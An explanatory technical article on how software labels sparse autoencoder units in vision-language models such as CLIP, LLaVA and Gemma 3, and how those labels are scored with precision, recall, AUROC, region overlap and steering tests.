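# Automated labelling of sparse autoencoder units in vision-language models, and how the labels are tested

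## Sparse autoencoder units in vision-language models and what a label claims

A vision-language model (VLM) is a neural network that relates images to text. It represents an image as long vectors of numbers, and a single number in such a vector rarely stands for anything a person could name. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a simpler network that researchers train on those vectors after the VLM is finished. The SAE rewrites each vector as a sum of a few entries from a large dictionary, and many of these entries respond to something recognisable, such as parrots or car crashes. Researchers call the entries features, latents, neurons or concepts; "unit" covers them all. Labelling a unit means describing in words what it responds to. Dictionaries contain thousands of units, often more than a hundred thousand, so software writes the labels and other software tests them.

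### Where the autoencoder sits

VLMs come in two kinds. The first includes CLIP, which OpenAI released in 2021, and the later SigLIP. These models have one encoder for images and one for text, trained to place a picture and its caption close together in a shared vector space. They can measure how well a sentence fits a picture but cannot generate text.

The other kind produces text, and *Sparse Autoencoders Learn Monosemantic Features in Vision-Language Models* (Pach, Karthik and colleagues, 2025) describes LLaVA as an example. A vision encoder taken from CLIP divides the image into small squares, called patches, and computes a vector for each, called a patch token. A projection then maps these vectors into the space that the language model uses for words, and the language model processes them together with the user's question. Gemma 3 and InternVL3 follow the same design. Gemma 3 makes 4,096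 patch tokens from each image of 896 by 896 pixels, while InternVL3 works at 448 by 448 pixels and makes 256.

Researchers attach SAEs at three places in these models.

- **The image-level vector.** CLIP's image encoder carries one extra token, the CLS token, that summarises the whole picture. Pach and colleagues trained most of their SAEs on this vector, at several depths of the encoder. Each unit then has one activation per image (the number that says how strongly it is on), and nothing shows which part of the image caused it.
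- **The patch tokens of the vision encoder.** Stevens, Chao and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders for Scientifically Rigorous Interpretation of Vision Models*, trained SAEs of 24,576 units on patch vectors from CLIP and from DINOv2, a vision model that learned without any text. Here a unit has an activation for every patch, so one can see where in the image it is on.
- **The layers of the language model.** Zhang, Shen and colleagues (2024), in *Large Multi-modal Models Can Interpret Features in Large Multi-modal Models*, placed theirs at the 25th layer of LLaVA-NeXT-8B, with 131,072 units. Text tokens pass through this layer too. As Lanza, Lee and Wermter (2026), in *Extraction and Analysis of Multimodal Concepts in Vision Language Models*, stress, a unit here may respond to image regions, to words or to both.

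### One patch through a TopK autoencoder

Much of the vision work borrows a design that Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*, worked out for text models at OpenAI. For an input vector $x$ with $d$ numbers and a dictionary of $n$ units, the design is

$$z = \mathrm{TopK}\big(W_{\mathrm{enc}}(x - b)\big), \qquad \hat{x} = W_{\mathrm{dec}}\,z + b, \qquad \mathcal{L} = \lVert x - \hat{x} \rVert_2^2 .$$

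The first equation is the encoder. It subtracts a learned offset $b$ and computes one score per unit. TopK keeps the $k$ largest scores, which are the activations, and sets the others to zero. The second equation is the decoder. Each unit has one column of $W_{\mathrm{dec}}$, its decoder direction, and the decoder adds up the directions of the active units, each multiplied by its activation. Training adjusts the matrices and the offset until the rebuilt vector $\hat{x}$ is close to $x$. The loss $\mathcal{L}$ contains no term for words or concepts, so any meaning a unit has is a by-product of training.

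Ferrando, Lopez-Cuena and colleagues (2026), in *Language Models Can Explain Visual Features via Steering*, used such an SAE (with a slightly different arrangement of the offsets) on Gemma 3's vision encoder, with 8,192 units and $k = 25$. For example, one patch of 14 by 14 pixels might show part of a branch. The SAE's encoder computes 8,192 scores from the patch's vector, and the SAE keeps 25 of them. If one of the 25 belongs to a unit for thin branches and its activation is 6, the SAE adds six times that unit's decoder direction to the sum. The other 24 units contribute in the same way, and the total approximates the original vector. The SAE repeats these steps for all 4,096 patches, so a single image yields about 100,000 non-zero activations.

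Older SAEs instead get their sparsity by setting negative scores to zero (an operation called ReLU) and adding a penalty on the sum of the activations to the loss. Stevens and colleagues still use this version. Gao and colleagues prefer TopK because the penalty pushes all activations towards zero, including those that should be large, and because $k$ directly fixes the number of active units.

### Dead units and mixed units

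Some units never activate. Gao and colleagues count a unit as dead if it has not activated in 10 million tokens, and they found that up to 90 percent of units were dead without countermeasures. They reduced this share by initialising the encoder as the transpose of the decoder and adding a loss term that trains dead units to reconstruct the error left by the other units. In their largest SAE, which has 16 million units, 7 percent were dead.

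Under TopK, a unit is live only if its score is positive and ranks among the $k$ highest on at least one input. This is hard for most units when the model's vectors share a large constant component, because the same units then rank highest every time. *On the Relationship Between Activation Outliers and Feature Death in Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) derives the extreme case, in which only $k$ of the $n$ units survive. With $k = 64$ and $n = 8{,}192$, 99.2 percent are dead. Real SAEs can have far fewer dead units; Ferrando and colleagues had 7,690 live units out of 8,192. A dead unit has no activating images to describe, so anyone who reports the share of units that received a label has to say whether the total includes dead units.

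Researchers turned to SAEs because the original neurons of a network are often polysemantic, meaning they respond to several unrelated things. Pach and colleagues show a neuron in CLIP that activates for both cellphones and rulers. The usual explanation is superposition, in which the model represents more concepts than it has neurons, so concepts have to share neurons. A larger dictionary with few active entries should give each concept its own entry, and to a fair extent it does. Pach and colleagues scored units by how similar their activating images are. In the last layer of CLIP, about 90 percent of SAE units scored higher than the original neurons, even when the SAE had no more units than the layer had neurons.

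Chiaburu, Motzkus and colleagues (2026), in *Verifying the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, point out that an SAE can have a large dictionary, sparse activations and nearly perpendicular decoder directions, yet have units that match nothing a person would recognise. In their view, these properties may be necessary for recognisable units but are not sufficient. A labelling system therefore needs a way to leave a unit unlabelled. In Zhang and colleagues' system, the explainer (the model that writes the label) returns a message that it cannot produce an explanation when it finds no common pattern.

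### From many patches to one number

When an SAE works on patches, each unit has hundreds or thousands of activations per image, which must be reduced to a single number to find the images that activate the unit most. Zhang and colleagues take the mean over the 576 patches of LLaVA's base image. Lanza and colleagues take separate means over the image tokens and the text tokens. Chiaburu and colleagues use the maximum for their image-level activations but pick the images for their explainer by the mean.

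The choice between maximum and mean pooling affects which images rank highest. Suppose a unit has an activation of 10 on one patch of the first image and zero elsewhere, and an activation of 1 on half the patches of the second and zero elsewhere. The first image ranks higher by maximum (10 against 1), but the second ranks higher by mean (0.5 against about 0.02). Mean pooling therefore favours images in which the trigger, such as sky or grass, covers a wide area, while maximum pooling favours images with one strong local response. An explainer that sees only the top five images may well label the same unit differently under each rule.

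### The two halves of a label's claim

Labelling a unit "Brazil" implies both that images of Brazilian things activate it and that other images do not. Stevens and colleagues tested both claims for a unit in CLIP. It responded to Rio de Janeiro's cityscape, the Brazilian flag and the patterned pavement of Copacabana, but not to Machu Picchu or the Argentinian flag. They then looked for a counterpart in DINOv2 and found a unit that also responded to the Brazilian images. Testing only the first claim would have suggested the same label for this unit, but the images that activated it most in ImageNet, a large photo collection, were of lamps.

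Precision and recall measure the two halves. A label's precision is the share of images fitting the label that activate the unit, and its recall is the share of activating images that fit the label. On the evidence above, "Brazil" has decent precision for the DINOv2 unit but very poor recall.

Labels can also be too broad. Gao and colleagues repeat an example from text models, a unit that activates at the end of "don't stop" or "can't stop". The label "stop" fits every activating text, so its recall is perfect, but the unit does not activate on most other uses of the word. They expect this kind of error to get worse as SAEs grow and units become more specific. The error is easy to miss because it can't be seen from activating examples alone.

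A label's precision depends heavily on how often the unit activates in the test images. Suppose 100 of 100,000 images activate the unit, and the label fits 90 of those and 1 percent of the rest, which is 999 images. Recall is 90 percent, but precision is 90 out of 1,089, or about 8 percent. Changing only the mix of test images, to 100 that activate the unit and 100 that don't, raises the same label's precision to about 99 percent, because it now fits 90 of the first group and about one of the second.

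Two other measures are common in the literature. One is F1, which combines precision $P$ and recall $R$ as $2PR/(P+R)$ and is low unless both are high. The label in the example has an F1 of 0.15 on the full set of images, while a plain average of its precision and recall would be a misleadingly high 0.49.

Unlike precision, recall and F1, AUROC (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) does not need a cut-off for when a unit counts as on. Ferrando and colleagues explain it as the probability that a random image that fits the label has a higher activation than a random image that does not. If three fitting images have activations of 5, 3 and 1 and two non-fitting images have 2 and 0, the fitting image has the higher activation in five of the six possible pairs, so the AUROC is 0.83. Guessing gives 0.5. AUROC does not depend on the proportion of test images that fit the label,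 which makes it easier to compare across units, but a rare unit's label can have both a high AUROC and a low precision.

### What turns a unit on and what the unit does

The claims so far are about which images activate the unit. A label can be right about that and wrong about how the active unit affects the model's output, or the reverse. Ferrando and colleagues distinguish the two as input-centric and output-centric explanations.

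Researchers test how a unit affects a model's output by steering the model. They add a multiple of the unit's decoder direction to the model's internal vectors, or fix the unit's activation at a chosen value, and compare the outputs with and without the change. Pach and colleagues steered LLaVA with a unit whose activating images show pencils. They gave the model a white image, asked for a short love poem and raised the unit's activation step by step. The poem first took on attributes of pencils and was eventually about pencils, so in this case the input label also describes the unit's effect on the output.

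The same researchers also report a golden retriever unit that, when they turn it up, can make LLaVA talk about dogs of any sort. They suspect that the language model draws coarser distinctions than the vision encoder, which would make "golden retriever" correct as an input label but too narrow as an output label. Some of their other units detect a feature but have no clear steering effect. Stevens and colleagues point out that a match between activations and a human concept does not prove that the concept drives the model's behaviour. High precision and recall are therefore not enough to show that it does.

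### Words, pictures and the case for automation

A hypothesis about a unit can be expressed in images instead of text. Stevens and colleagues show the pictures that activate a unit most, with the responsible patches highlighted, and let the viewer draw the conclusion. This helps with textures and layouts that have no everyday name. However, someone still has to interpret the pictures, a drawback that *Network Dissection* (Bau, Zhou and colleagues, 2017) raised about visualisations in general. Five photographs of birds on branches are compatible with "bird", "branch" and "bird on a branch", whereas a text label specifies one reading. Text is also searchable, and a second model can use it to predict whether the unit will activate on new images, which is how many of the tests work.

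Software writes the labels because the dictionaries are too large to label by hand. At one minute per unit, a person would need about 2,200 hours, more than a working year, to label the 131,072 units of Zhang and colleagues, which cover a single layer of a single model. Lanza and colleagues, who study an SAE of the same size, also call manual labelling infeasible. Automatic labelling still takes noticeable time. Both groups evaluated only 5,000 of the units, and a complete run of Lanza and colleagues' procedure took about 30 hours on two H100 graphics processors. Among the competing automatic methods, some look up the closest word in a shared image-text space, some describe the images that activate the unit, and some switch the unit on and observe the effect.

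Automatic labelling is older than SAEs, and the early systems labelled the network's own neurons. For *Network Dissection*, Bau and colleagues assembled Broden, a set of images in which nearly every pixel is labelled with concepts such as objects, parts, materials and colours. They marked the regions where a neuron's activation was in its top 0.5 percent and compared these with the annotated regions for each concept, using intersection over union (IoU), the area two regions share divided by the total area they cover. A neuron counted as a detector for a concept if the IoU exceeded 0.04. A neuron that responded to something outside Broden's vocabulary could not get a good score. Five years later, *Natural Language Descriptions of Deep Visual Features* (2022) introduced MILAN, which has no fixed vocabulary. The researchers showed people the 15 most activating images for each of about 20,000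 neurons, with the active regions marked, asked what the regions had in common, and trained a captioning model on the answers. For a new neuron with example regions $E$, MILAN picks the description $d$ with the highest value of $\log p(d \mid E) - \lambda \log p(d)$, which favours descriptions that suit these regions but would not suit just any neuron. *CoSy* (2024), a paper on evaluating such descriptions, lists the reliance on this hand-annotated dataset as MILAN's main limit. MILAN also made errors, such as labelling brass instruments as noodle dishes and describing the surroundings instead of the marked region. Ferrando and colleagues found the second error again in 2026, in labels from far larger models, and call it contextual bias.

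## Naming a unit by its closest word in a shared image-text space

When an SAE works on CLIP's final image vector, each decoder direction lies in the space that CLIP's images and texts share. One can therefore label a unit by computing the text vector of every word in a long list and choosing the word whose vector is closest in direction to the unit's. This labelling method takes the least compute, and it needs no example images or text-generating model. Rao, Mahajan and colleagues (2024) proposed it for SAE units in *Discover-then-Name*.

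### The naming rule

Rao and colleagues wanted an image classifier that bases its decisions on named concepts. Earlier classifiers of this kind often started from concepts that a language model had suggested for the task, with no guarantee that CLIP could detect them. Rao and colleagues reversed the order. They first trained a ReLU SAE with 8,192 units on image vectors from a CLIP model, using the pictures of CC3M, a collection of captioned web images. The captions played no part in this training, so no word influenced what the units became. They then passed the 20,000 most frequent English words through CLIP's text encoder. A unit $c$ with decoder direction $p_c$ gets the name

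$$s_c = \arg\max_{v \in \mathcal{V}} \, \cos\big(p_c, \mathcal{T}(v)\big),$$

where $\mathcal{V}$ is the vocabulary and $\mathcal{T}(v)$ is the text vector of the word $v$. The cosine is 1 for two vectors with the same direction, 0 for perpendicular ones and −1 for opposite ones. (The formula printed in the paper has "arg min", but the text and the overview figure make clear that the highest cosine wins.) Naming every unit takes about 164 million cosines, which a computer can obtain from a single matrix multiplication.

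A unit's decoder direction is what the SAE would output, apart from any offset, if only that unit were active. The rule therefore picks the word that would best caption an image containing only the unit's concept. This is reasonable because CLIP's training raised the cosine similarity between the embeddings of images and their captions.

The rule also relies on image vectors being roughly sums of concept vectors. Bhalla, Oesterling and colleagues (2024), in *Interpreting CLIP with Sparse Linear Concept Embeddings (SpLiCE)*, checked this by pasting two pictures into opposite corners of a blank image. For ImageNet pictures, the best weighted sum of the two separate vectors had nearly equal weights, 0.48 and 0.45. Its cosine with the vector of the combined image was 0.76, so the vectors add up only approximately.

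For example, suppose the space has three dimensions and a unit for thin branches has the decoder direction (0.8, 0.6, 0). The vocabulary has three words, "branch" at (0.6, 0, 0.8), "bird" at (0, 0.6, 0.8) and "lamp" at (−0.6, 0, 0.8). All these vectors have length 1, so the cosine is the sum of the products of matching coordinates. "Branch" scores 0.8 × 0.6 = 0.48, "bird" scores 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.36 and "lamp" scores −0.48, so the unit is named "branch". If "branch" were not in the vocabulary, the unit would be named "bird", and the lower cosine would be the only hint that the name was wrong.

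### Whether the names fit

Rao and colleagues tested the names in a user study. They ranked the units by cosine similarity to their names and drew five at random from the top 2,000, five from the middle 4,192 and five from the bottom 2,000. For each unit, 22 participants saw 12 strongly activating images from three datasets and rated on a five-point scale whether the images had a concept in common and whether the name described it. For comparison, participants rated nine of CLIP's original neurons, named by an older method. The SAE units generally scored higher on both questions, and units with a higher cosine similarity had more consistent images.

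This is encouraging but weak evidence. The survey covered only 15 of 8,192 units, and the researchers circulated it internally. The comparison also changes both the units and the naming method, so it can't show which raised the ratings. Because participants saw only activating images, a name that was far too broad could still get a high rating.

A second test used SUN Attributes, a set of scene photographs annotated with 102 attributes. Rao and colleagues took the attributes as the vocabulary, dropped units with a low cosine to their closest word, and merged units with the same name. They predicted an attribute whenever the matching unit's activation exceeded a threshold. They scored the predictions with the Jaccard index, the number of correctly predicted attributes divided by the number that were predicted, present or both. The named units scored 18.3 percent, compared with 22.0 percent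 for CLIP's own cosine between the image and the attribute word, without an SAE. The named units were thus somewhat worse at detecting attributes than the words' own text vectors, although part of the gap may come from attributes for which the SAE has no unit.

More indirect evidence comes from a classifier that Rao and colleagues trained to tell land birds from water birds, using photographs in which the background always matched the bird. The classifier used five units per class, and the researchers sorted these ten by name into bird concepts, such as "sparrow" and "gull", and other concepts, such as "forest" and "beach". Keeping only the bird units raised accuracy on photographs with mixed backgrounds from 82.8 to 89.4 percent, and removing them lowered it to 60.8 percent. These changes would be unlikely if the names were unrelated to what the units respond to. The accuracy of their ImageNet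 classifier (72.9 percent, against 73.3 for one trained on the raw CLIP vectors) is not evidence for the names, because the classifier uses only the units' activations and not their names.

Another limitation of the rule is that it names the decoder direction, while the encoder determines which images activate the unit, and the two need not agree. The user study could only partly test for this mismatch. Rao and colleagues show a unit named "plane" that activates for an airport terminal, which they attribute to correlations that CLIP has learned. Whatever the cause, "plane" does not fully describe the images that activate the unit.

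### Matching activations over many images

*CLIP-Dissect* (Oikarinen and Weng, 2022) introduced the older method from the user study. The method compares activations across many images, so it doesn't need a decoder direction.

1. CLIP scores every image in a large unlabelled set against every word in the vocabulary.
2. The network under study processes the same images, and the software records the neuron's activation on each, averaged over all positions in the image.
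3. The neuron gets the word whose scores best match its activations.

CLIP supplies only the words here. The network under study can be any image model, and the neuron can sit in any layer.

The results depend heavily on how one measures the match. Oikarinen and Weng tested several measures on the last layer of an ImageNet classifier, where each neuron stands for a known class. With the 1,000 class names as vocabulary and ImageNet's validation images as probes, a plain cosine between scores and activations found the right name for 15.9 percent of neurons. They suspect that it gives too much weight to images that barely activate the neuron. Their preferred measure, SoftWPMI, found 95.0 percent. For a word $t$ it is

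$$\sum_x \log\big(1 + w(x)\,(p(t \mid x) - 1)\big) - \lambda \log p(t).$$

Here $p(t \mid x)$ is the probability that CLIP assigns to word $t$ given image $x$, and $w(x)$ is the estimated chance that the image is one of the neuron's true examples. The weight $w(x)$ falls from 0.998 for the most activating image to 0.97 for the hundredth and is zero for all others. Images with weights near 1 contribute about $\log p(t \mid x)$, and those with zero weight contribute nothing. The last term penalises words that also suit the images of other neurons, much like the correction in MILAN.

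The method uses only a neuron's top 100 images. Images that fit the word but don't activate the neuron have no effect on the score, so labels can be too broad.

Hidden neurons have no known class to compare a description with, so Oikarinen and Weng checked 500 randomly chosen neurons themselves and judged 65.5 percent of the descriptions a good match. Their method labelled five layers of a ResNet-50, a standard image classifier, in just under four minutes, compared with about 55 minutes for MILAN.

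CLIP-Dissect can also name things that appear in none of the probe images. Using images from CIFAR-100, which has no dogs or birds, it found the correct breed for 46 of 118 dog neurons and the correct species for 22 of 59 bird neurons. It identified a heron neuron from pictures of dolphins and dinosaurs. This is useful when the probe images lack a concept, but someone who looks at a neuron's top images may not see what the label describes.

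SAE units can also be named by matching each one to its closest word in a shared image-text space. *Interpretable and Steerable Concept Bottleneck Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) does this and averages each unit's best match score to measure how interpretable the units are. A unit with a clear meaning can lower this average if the vocabulary has no word for it.

### Naming a unit by the words that activate it

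A third option is to feed words to the model and see which units they activate. This works badly for ordinary SAEs on CLIP because many of their units respond only to images or only to text. *Decomposing multimodal embedding spaces with group-sparse autoencoders* (2026) describes the same problem as very poor alignment between the SAE's sparse codes for a picture and its caption.

Qin, Venhoff and colleagues (2026), in *Sparse CLIP*, avoided the problem by training a CLIP model whose output is sparse. They widened the final vector from 768 to 55,296 numbers and set negative values to zero, but kept CLIP's usual training on matching images and captions. Fewer than 1 percent of the entries are nonzero for a typical image. Each entry serves as a unit, and the model has no SAE or decoder directions. Each unit is named after the word that activates it most, from a vocabulary of 98,619 words. Qin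 and colleagues built this vocabulary from the first word of every synonym set in WordNet, a lexical database, and the 20,000 common words that Oikarinen and Weng had used.

Naming a unit by its closest word works only if the unit's top words and top images agree. Qin and colleagues compared the two using 80,000 images and report a high correlation for most units, but they give no score and support the claim only with pictured examples. The words and images seem to match in the units for dogs, cats and David Beckham. A "British" unit activates for pictures of British currency, buildings and food, but its top words are mostly names of cities, so the single top word would be too narrow. Another unit's top word is "conjunctivitis", but some of its images show eye make-up.

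They computed how much of each unit's activation comes from images and how much from text, and found that most units respond to both. A unit that responded to pictures of dogs and to the word "tax" would count as a success, because this measure doesn't test whether the images and text are related in meaning.

Their steering experiment comes closer to testing the names. They attached the sparse encoder to a language model and asked it for the main subject of each of 50,000 ImageNet images. For each image, they switched off the units that the text of the correct label activates most and turned up those for another, randomly chosen label. The answers moved away from the correct label and towards the new one, as measured by a sentence-similarity model. So, on average, units selected by text carry matching visual content. However, the experiment worked best with one or two units per label, and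 ImageNet has only 1,000 labels, so at that setting it covers at most 2,000 of the 55,296 units.

### Some word is always nearest

The nearest-word rule gives every unit a name, even units with no recognisable meaning. Before the user study, Rao and colleagues showed participants a practice example named "specified", whose images shared no clear concept. The units with the lowest cosines also did poorly in the study.

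A minimum cosine would remove many of these names, but the right threshold is hard to choose. The CLIP vectors in the study have 1,024 dimensions. At that size, the cosine between two random directions has a standard deviation of about 0.03, and the largest of 20,000 independent cosines would be about four standard deviations above zero. A meaningless direction would therefore reach roughly 0.13 by chance. Real word vectors are not independent, however, and a larger vocabulary raises the figure. Naming a few thousand random directions with the same vocabulary and measuring their cosines is a safer way to find the chance level. Zaigrajew, Baniecki and Biecek (2025), in *Interpreting CLIP with Hierarchical Sparse Autoencoders*, apply the naming rule of Rao and colleagues but keep only names that pass a validity filter.

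### The modality gap

Even a correct name can have a low cosine, because CLIP places images and texts in two separate cones within the shared space, a separation known as the modality gap. Bhalla and colleagues found that the cosines between two images, or between two captions, cluster at positive values, while those between an image and a caption cluster closer to zero.

The invented example contains a small version of it. All three words have 0.8 as their third coordinate and the unit's direction has 0, so no word with that third coordinate could score above 0.6, however well it fitted. Subtracting the shared 0.8 and rescaling the word vectors to length 1 raises "branch" from 0.48 to 0.8 and "bird" from 0.36 to 0.6, but doesn't change the order of the words.

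An offset that all words share does not change their order by itself, since it adds the same amount to every cosine. But if the decoder directions contain some of what all images have in common, words near the image cone score higher for every unit, which can change the order. Bhalla and colleagues subtract the average image vector from images and the average word vector from words, then rescale both. Rao and colleagues' naming rule does not include this step.

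Centring can't correct differences that vary from concept to concept. Lee, Kwon and colleagues (2026), in *Same Concept, Different Directions*, trained one SAE on image vectors and another on text vectors from each of four CLIP-type models. They paired units whose activations rise and fall together on matching images and captions, then compared their decoder directions. If a concept had the same direction in images and text, the cosine would be close to 1. It was 0.58 for a pair of baseball units in CLIP and 0.50 for a pair of policeman units. The cosines did not cluster near 1 in any of the four models, even for the most strongly correlated pairs.

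This refutes the idea that a concept has one direction for both images and text, but the naming rule can still work. It gives a wrong name only if another word lies closer than the correct one, and 0.58 is far above what random directions produce. The rule is likely to fail on fine distinctions, such as "branch" against "twig", where the correct word is closest by only a small margin.

### What one word leaves out

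Rao and colleagues show how much a unit's name depends on the vocabulary. Two of their units were both named "bridge", although one responded to arch bridges and the other to suspension bridges. When the researchers added "arch bridge" and "suspension bridge" to the vocabulary, each unit got the right name. When they removed "bridge", the units were named "prague" and "lisbon", after two cities with prominent bridges of these kinds. On Oikarinen and Weng's ImageNet classifier, the average similarity between labels and true class names, where 1 is a perfect match, rose from 0.42 with a vocabulary of 3,000 words to 0.53 with 20,000. It was 0.97 when the vocabulary was the class names themselves. Their 95 percent accuracy was therefore achieved with the right answer guaranteed to be in the vocabulary, which it never is for an SAE unit.

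Adding phrases to the vocabulary helps only up to a point. Bhalla and colleagues use 10,000 single words and 5,000 two-word phrases such as "birthday party", and rebuild each image vector as a sum of a few entries. The rebuilt vectors work almost as well as the originals for classifying images, but their cosine similarity to the originals is clearly below 1. They take the missing part to be non-semantic, but some of it may be visual content that short phrases don't capture and an SAE unit can represent.

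Relations are even harder to label. The 20,000 common words already form 400 million ordered pairs, and "bird on a branch" needs more than two words. Bhalla and colleagues also cite evidence that models like CLIP treat a text much like an unordered bag of words. If so, "dog chasing cat" and "cat chasing dog" have similar vectors, and adding both phrases to the vocabulary would do little to tell them apart.

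These methods also lose information about textures and positions. CLIP-Dissect averages a neuron's activation over the whole image, which Oikarinen and Weng name as the method's main limitation. It still finds many colours and simple patterns, but it sometimes gives a low-level neuron the name of an object or scene. The units of Rao and colleagues carry no position either, because their SAE works on image-level vectors.

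The nearest-word rule works only if a unit's decoder direction is in the same space as the text vectors. This rules out CLIP's middle layers, whose vectors have yet to pass through the rest of the encoder, and DINOv2, which has no text encoder. CLIP-Dissect can label units in both cases because it needs only their activations on a set of images. However, it chooses labels from a fixed list, whereas a multimodal model shown the activating images can write a description of any length.

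## Describing a unit from the images that activate it

To have a multimodal model describe a unit, researchers usually show it the images that activate the unit most and ask what they have in common:

1. The software runs a large set of images through the model under study and its SAE, and reduces each unit's patch activations to one number per image.
2. For each unit, it picks the $k$ images with the highest numbers, called exemplars.
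3. It marks the patches where the unit is on.
4. It sends the marked exemplars to the explainer, with a prompt that asks for their common element.

Ferrando and colleagues write the last step as

$$\mathbf{e}_i \sim m_{\mathrm{exp}}\big(\mathbf{e} \mid P, \mathcal{T}_i^k\big),$$

where the explainer $m_{\mathrm{exp}}$ generates the label $\mathbf{e}_i$ of unit $i$ from the prompt $P$ and the unit's exemplars $\mathcal{T}_i^k$. The unit influences the label only through its exemplars. If a unit responds to parrots and, more weakly, to tulips, and its five strongest images all show parrots, the label won't mention tulips.

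The image set has to be large enough to contain good exemplars. Ferrando and colleagues found that labels improved as the set grew, but only slowly beyond about 15,000 images. A larger dictionary with rarer units probably needs more images, because a unit that activates on one image in 20,000 has, on average, less than one exemplar in a set of 15,000.

### LLaVA explained by a larger LLaVA

Zhang and colleagues describe their system as the first of this kind for multimodal models. To explain the units of LLaVA-NeXT-8B, they used LLaVA-OV-72B, a related model with nine times as many parameters. Their 46,684 images came from LLaVA's training data and other collections.

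At 576 patches per image, the set contains about 27 million patches, and a full table of activations for 131,072 units would have 3.5 trillion entries. Because the TopK SAE keeps only 256 units active per patch, the researchers could store just those activations, which cuts the number of entries by a factor of 512. For each unit, they then ranked the images by mean activation, took the top five, and blacked out everything except the most strongly activated patches.

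Zhang and colleagues instruct the explainer to consider only the visible regions and to state briefly, without interpretation, what they share. The explainer described one unit's regions as consistently showing French fries. For another unit, it produced a longer sentence about railway tracks in varying light and perspective, which a small language model shortened to "Railway tracks". The explainer may decline to answer when it finds no pattern or when only a few scattered spots are visible. Because of the second rule, a unit for small, scattered things such as distant street lamps could go unlabelled even though it has a clear meaning.

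Zhang and colleagues scored the labels of 5,000 units. A segmentation model marked whatever the label named in the unit's five exemplars, and the overlap (IoU) between the marked area and the unit's active region averaged 0.20. The CLIP similarity between label and images was 23.6 (the cosine times 100). On randomly drawn images, the IoU was 0.005 and the CLIP similarity was 18.2. GPT-4o and human experts also judged whether labels matched the highlighted regions. GPT-4o accepted 89 percent of them, and the experts accepted 75 percent.

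The results differ by type of concept. The overlap was 0.39 for materials but 0.10 for colours, and the CLIP similarity for colours was 20.3, barely above the random baseline of 19.6. Humans accepted only 60 percent of the labels for colours and for parts of objects, while GPT-4o accepted about 90 percent of each. The human figures come from 60 labels across six types, but they suggest that GPT-4o was too lenient with these two. A low overlap does not always mean a bad label, since Zhang and colleagues consider "Written words or phrase" accurate for the active regions even though its overlap was 0.10.

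These scores are weak evidence that the labels are right. The overlap and the CLIP similarity were computed on the same five images the explainer saw, so a label that fits only those five would score well. The test also includes no similar images that don't activate the unit, so "fried food" might score nearly as well as "French fries". The random-image baseline is easy to beat because most units are off in most images, and the overlap is then close to zero whatever the label.

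The pipeline seems to work at other depths and in another model. With 100 units from each of three layers, the overlap was 0.30 at layer 8, 0.31 at layer 25 and 0.40 at layer 32. In InstructBLIP-7B, which connects vision and language differently, the CLIP similarity was 28.0, compared with 17.7 for random images.

Zhang and colleagues list the size of their image set as a limitation. They could not store activations for a larger and more varied set, so they may have counted some working units as inactive. Running the explainer also takes a lot of compute. To label all 131,072 units, it would have to process 655,360 exemplars, 14 times as many images as the smaller model processed to find those exemplars.

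### Masks and heatmaps

A mask hides the patches where the unit is off, while a heatmap leaves the whole image visible and colours the patches where the unit is on. Ferrando and colleagues tried both on the same units, with five exemplars each and nearly identical prompts. They asked the explainer to ignore the pixelated look of the masked images and the green tint of the heatmaps.

Heatmap labels and mask labels each did better on some measures. One test generates new images from a label and checks whether they activate the unit more than random photographs do. On Gemma 3's middle layer, heatmap labels had an AUROC of 0.79 and mask labels 0.72. In a test of region overlap, mask labels scored slightly higher, at 0.211 against 0.198. On InternVL3, the AUROCs were almost equal (0.775 for heatmaps and 0.768 for masks), and masks again had the better overlap.

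Masks are much better than heatmaps at preventing the explainer from naming an animal when the unit responds to the background. Ferrando and colleagues examined 300 units for which the exemplar-based label and a label from another method differed most in overlap score. They counted how often the other method named a background, such as branches, while the exemplar-based label named an animal. On Gemma 3, this happened for 7.7 percent of the units with masks and 47.7 percent with heatmaps. (The count printed next to 47.7 percent is 125, which would be 41.7 percent of 300.) On InternVL3, it happened for 6.3 percent with masks and 41.7 percent with heatmaps. These are not error rates for units in general, because the researchers chose units whose labels disagreed. The gap has an obvious cause, since a mask removes the animal from the explainer's input and a heatmap doesn't.

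Heatmap labels contain more of these errors but still do as well or better with generated images, possibly because those images also contain whatever activates the unit. For example, an image generated from "bird perched on a branch" contains a branch, so it activates the branch unit even though the label is wrong about the cause.

Both forms of marking rely on the active patches to show what the unit responds to. Han, Kim and Kwak (2025), in *Causal Interpretation of Sparse Autoencoder Features in Vision*, found that these patches often don't show this in the later layers of CLIP. Each layer mixes information between patches, so a unit can be active on one patch because of something elsewhere in the image. One unit, which they call "Despair", is active only when an image contains both spilled pills and a frowning face. In one image, its strongest activation is on a patch of background floor,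 so a mask would show the explainer the floor and hide the pills and the face.

To find the cause of an activation, Han and colleagues trace it back through the network and assign each input patch a share of it. They tested this by starting from a blank image and adding patches of the original, those with the largest share first. The activation recovered faster than when they added the most active patches first. They also inspected the first 100 units of each layer by hand, looking for units whose active patches differed from the patches that caused the activation. Such units were rare before layer 9 but made up about 14 percent at layer 22, where they often stood for abstract or combined concepts such as "three" or "knight in armour". The count depends on the researchers' judgement, and the method needs a backward pass through the network for each activation. Still, the results suggest that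 researchers could mark the causes of an activation instead of its location, at least for late layers.

### Exemplars with nothing in common

Asking for the common element in a set of images only makes sense if there is one. Hoang, Vu and Thai (2024) labelled neurons with GPT-4V in *LLM-assisted Concept Discovery*. When the exemplars had no single theme, GPT-4V tended to refuse. In other cases it gave useless answers, such as that the image features a variety of objects in different settings. The researchers added such answers to the prompt as examples of what not to write, which helped to some extent.

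They also filtered the exemplars. From a neuron's strongly activating images, they kept a group of fixed size, chosen so that its two least similar images were as similar as possible according to CLIP. This makes a label easier to write but hides polysemantic neurons. If a neuron responded equally to parrots and tulips, the filter would keep images of only one, and the label would look clear.

*Select, Hypothesize and Verify* (2026) describes a method that selects up to 20 strongly activating images per neuron, sorts them into clusters, and asks a VLM for a separate hypothesis for each cluster. *Neuron Populations Exhibit Divergent Selectivity with Scale* (2026) uses a more direct approach, giving a VLM a grid of the top 20 images with heatmaps and asking whether the neuron responds to one visual feature or several unrelated ones.

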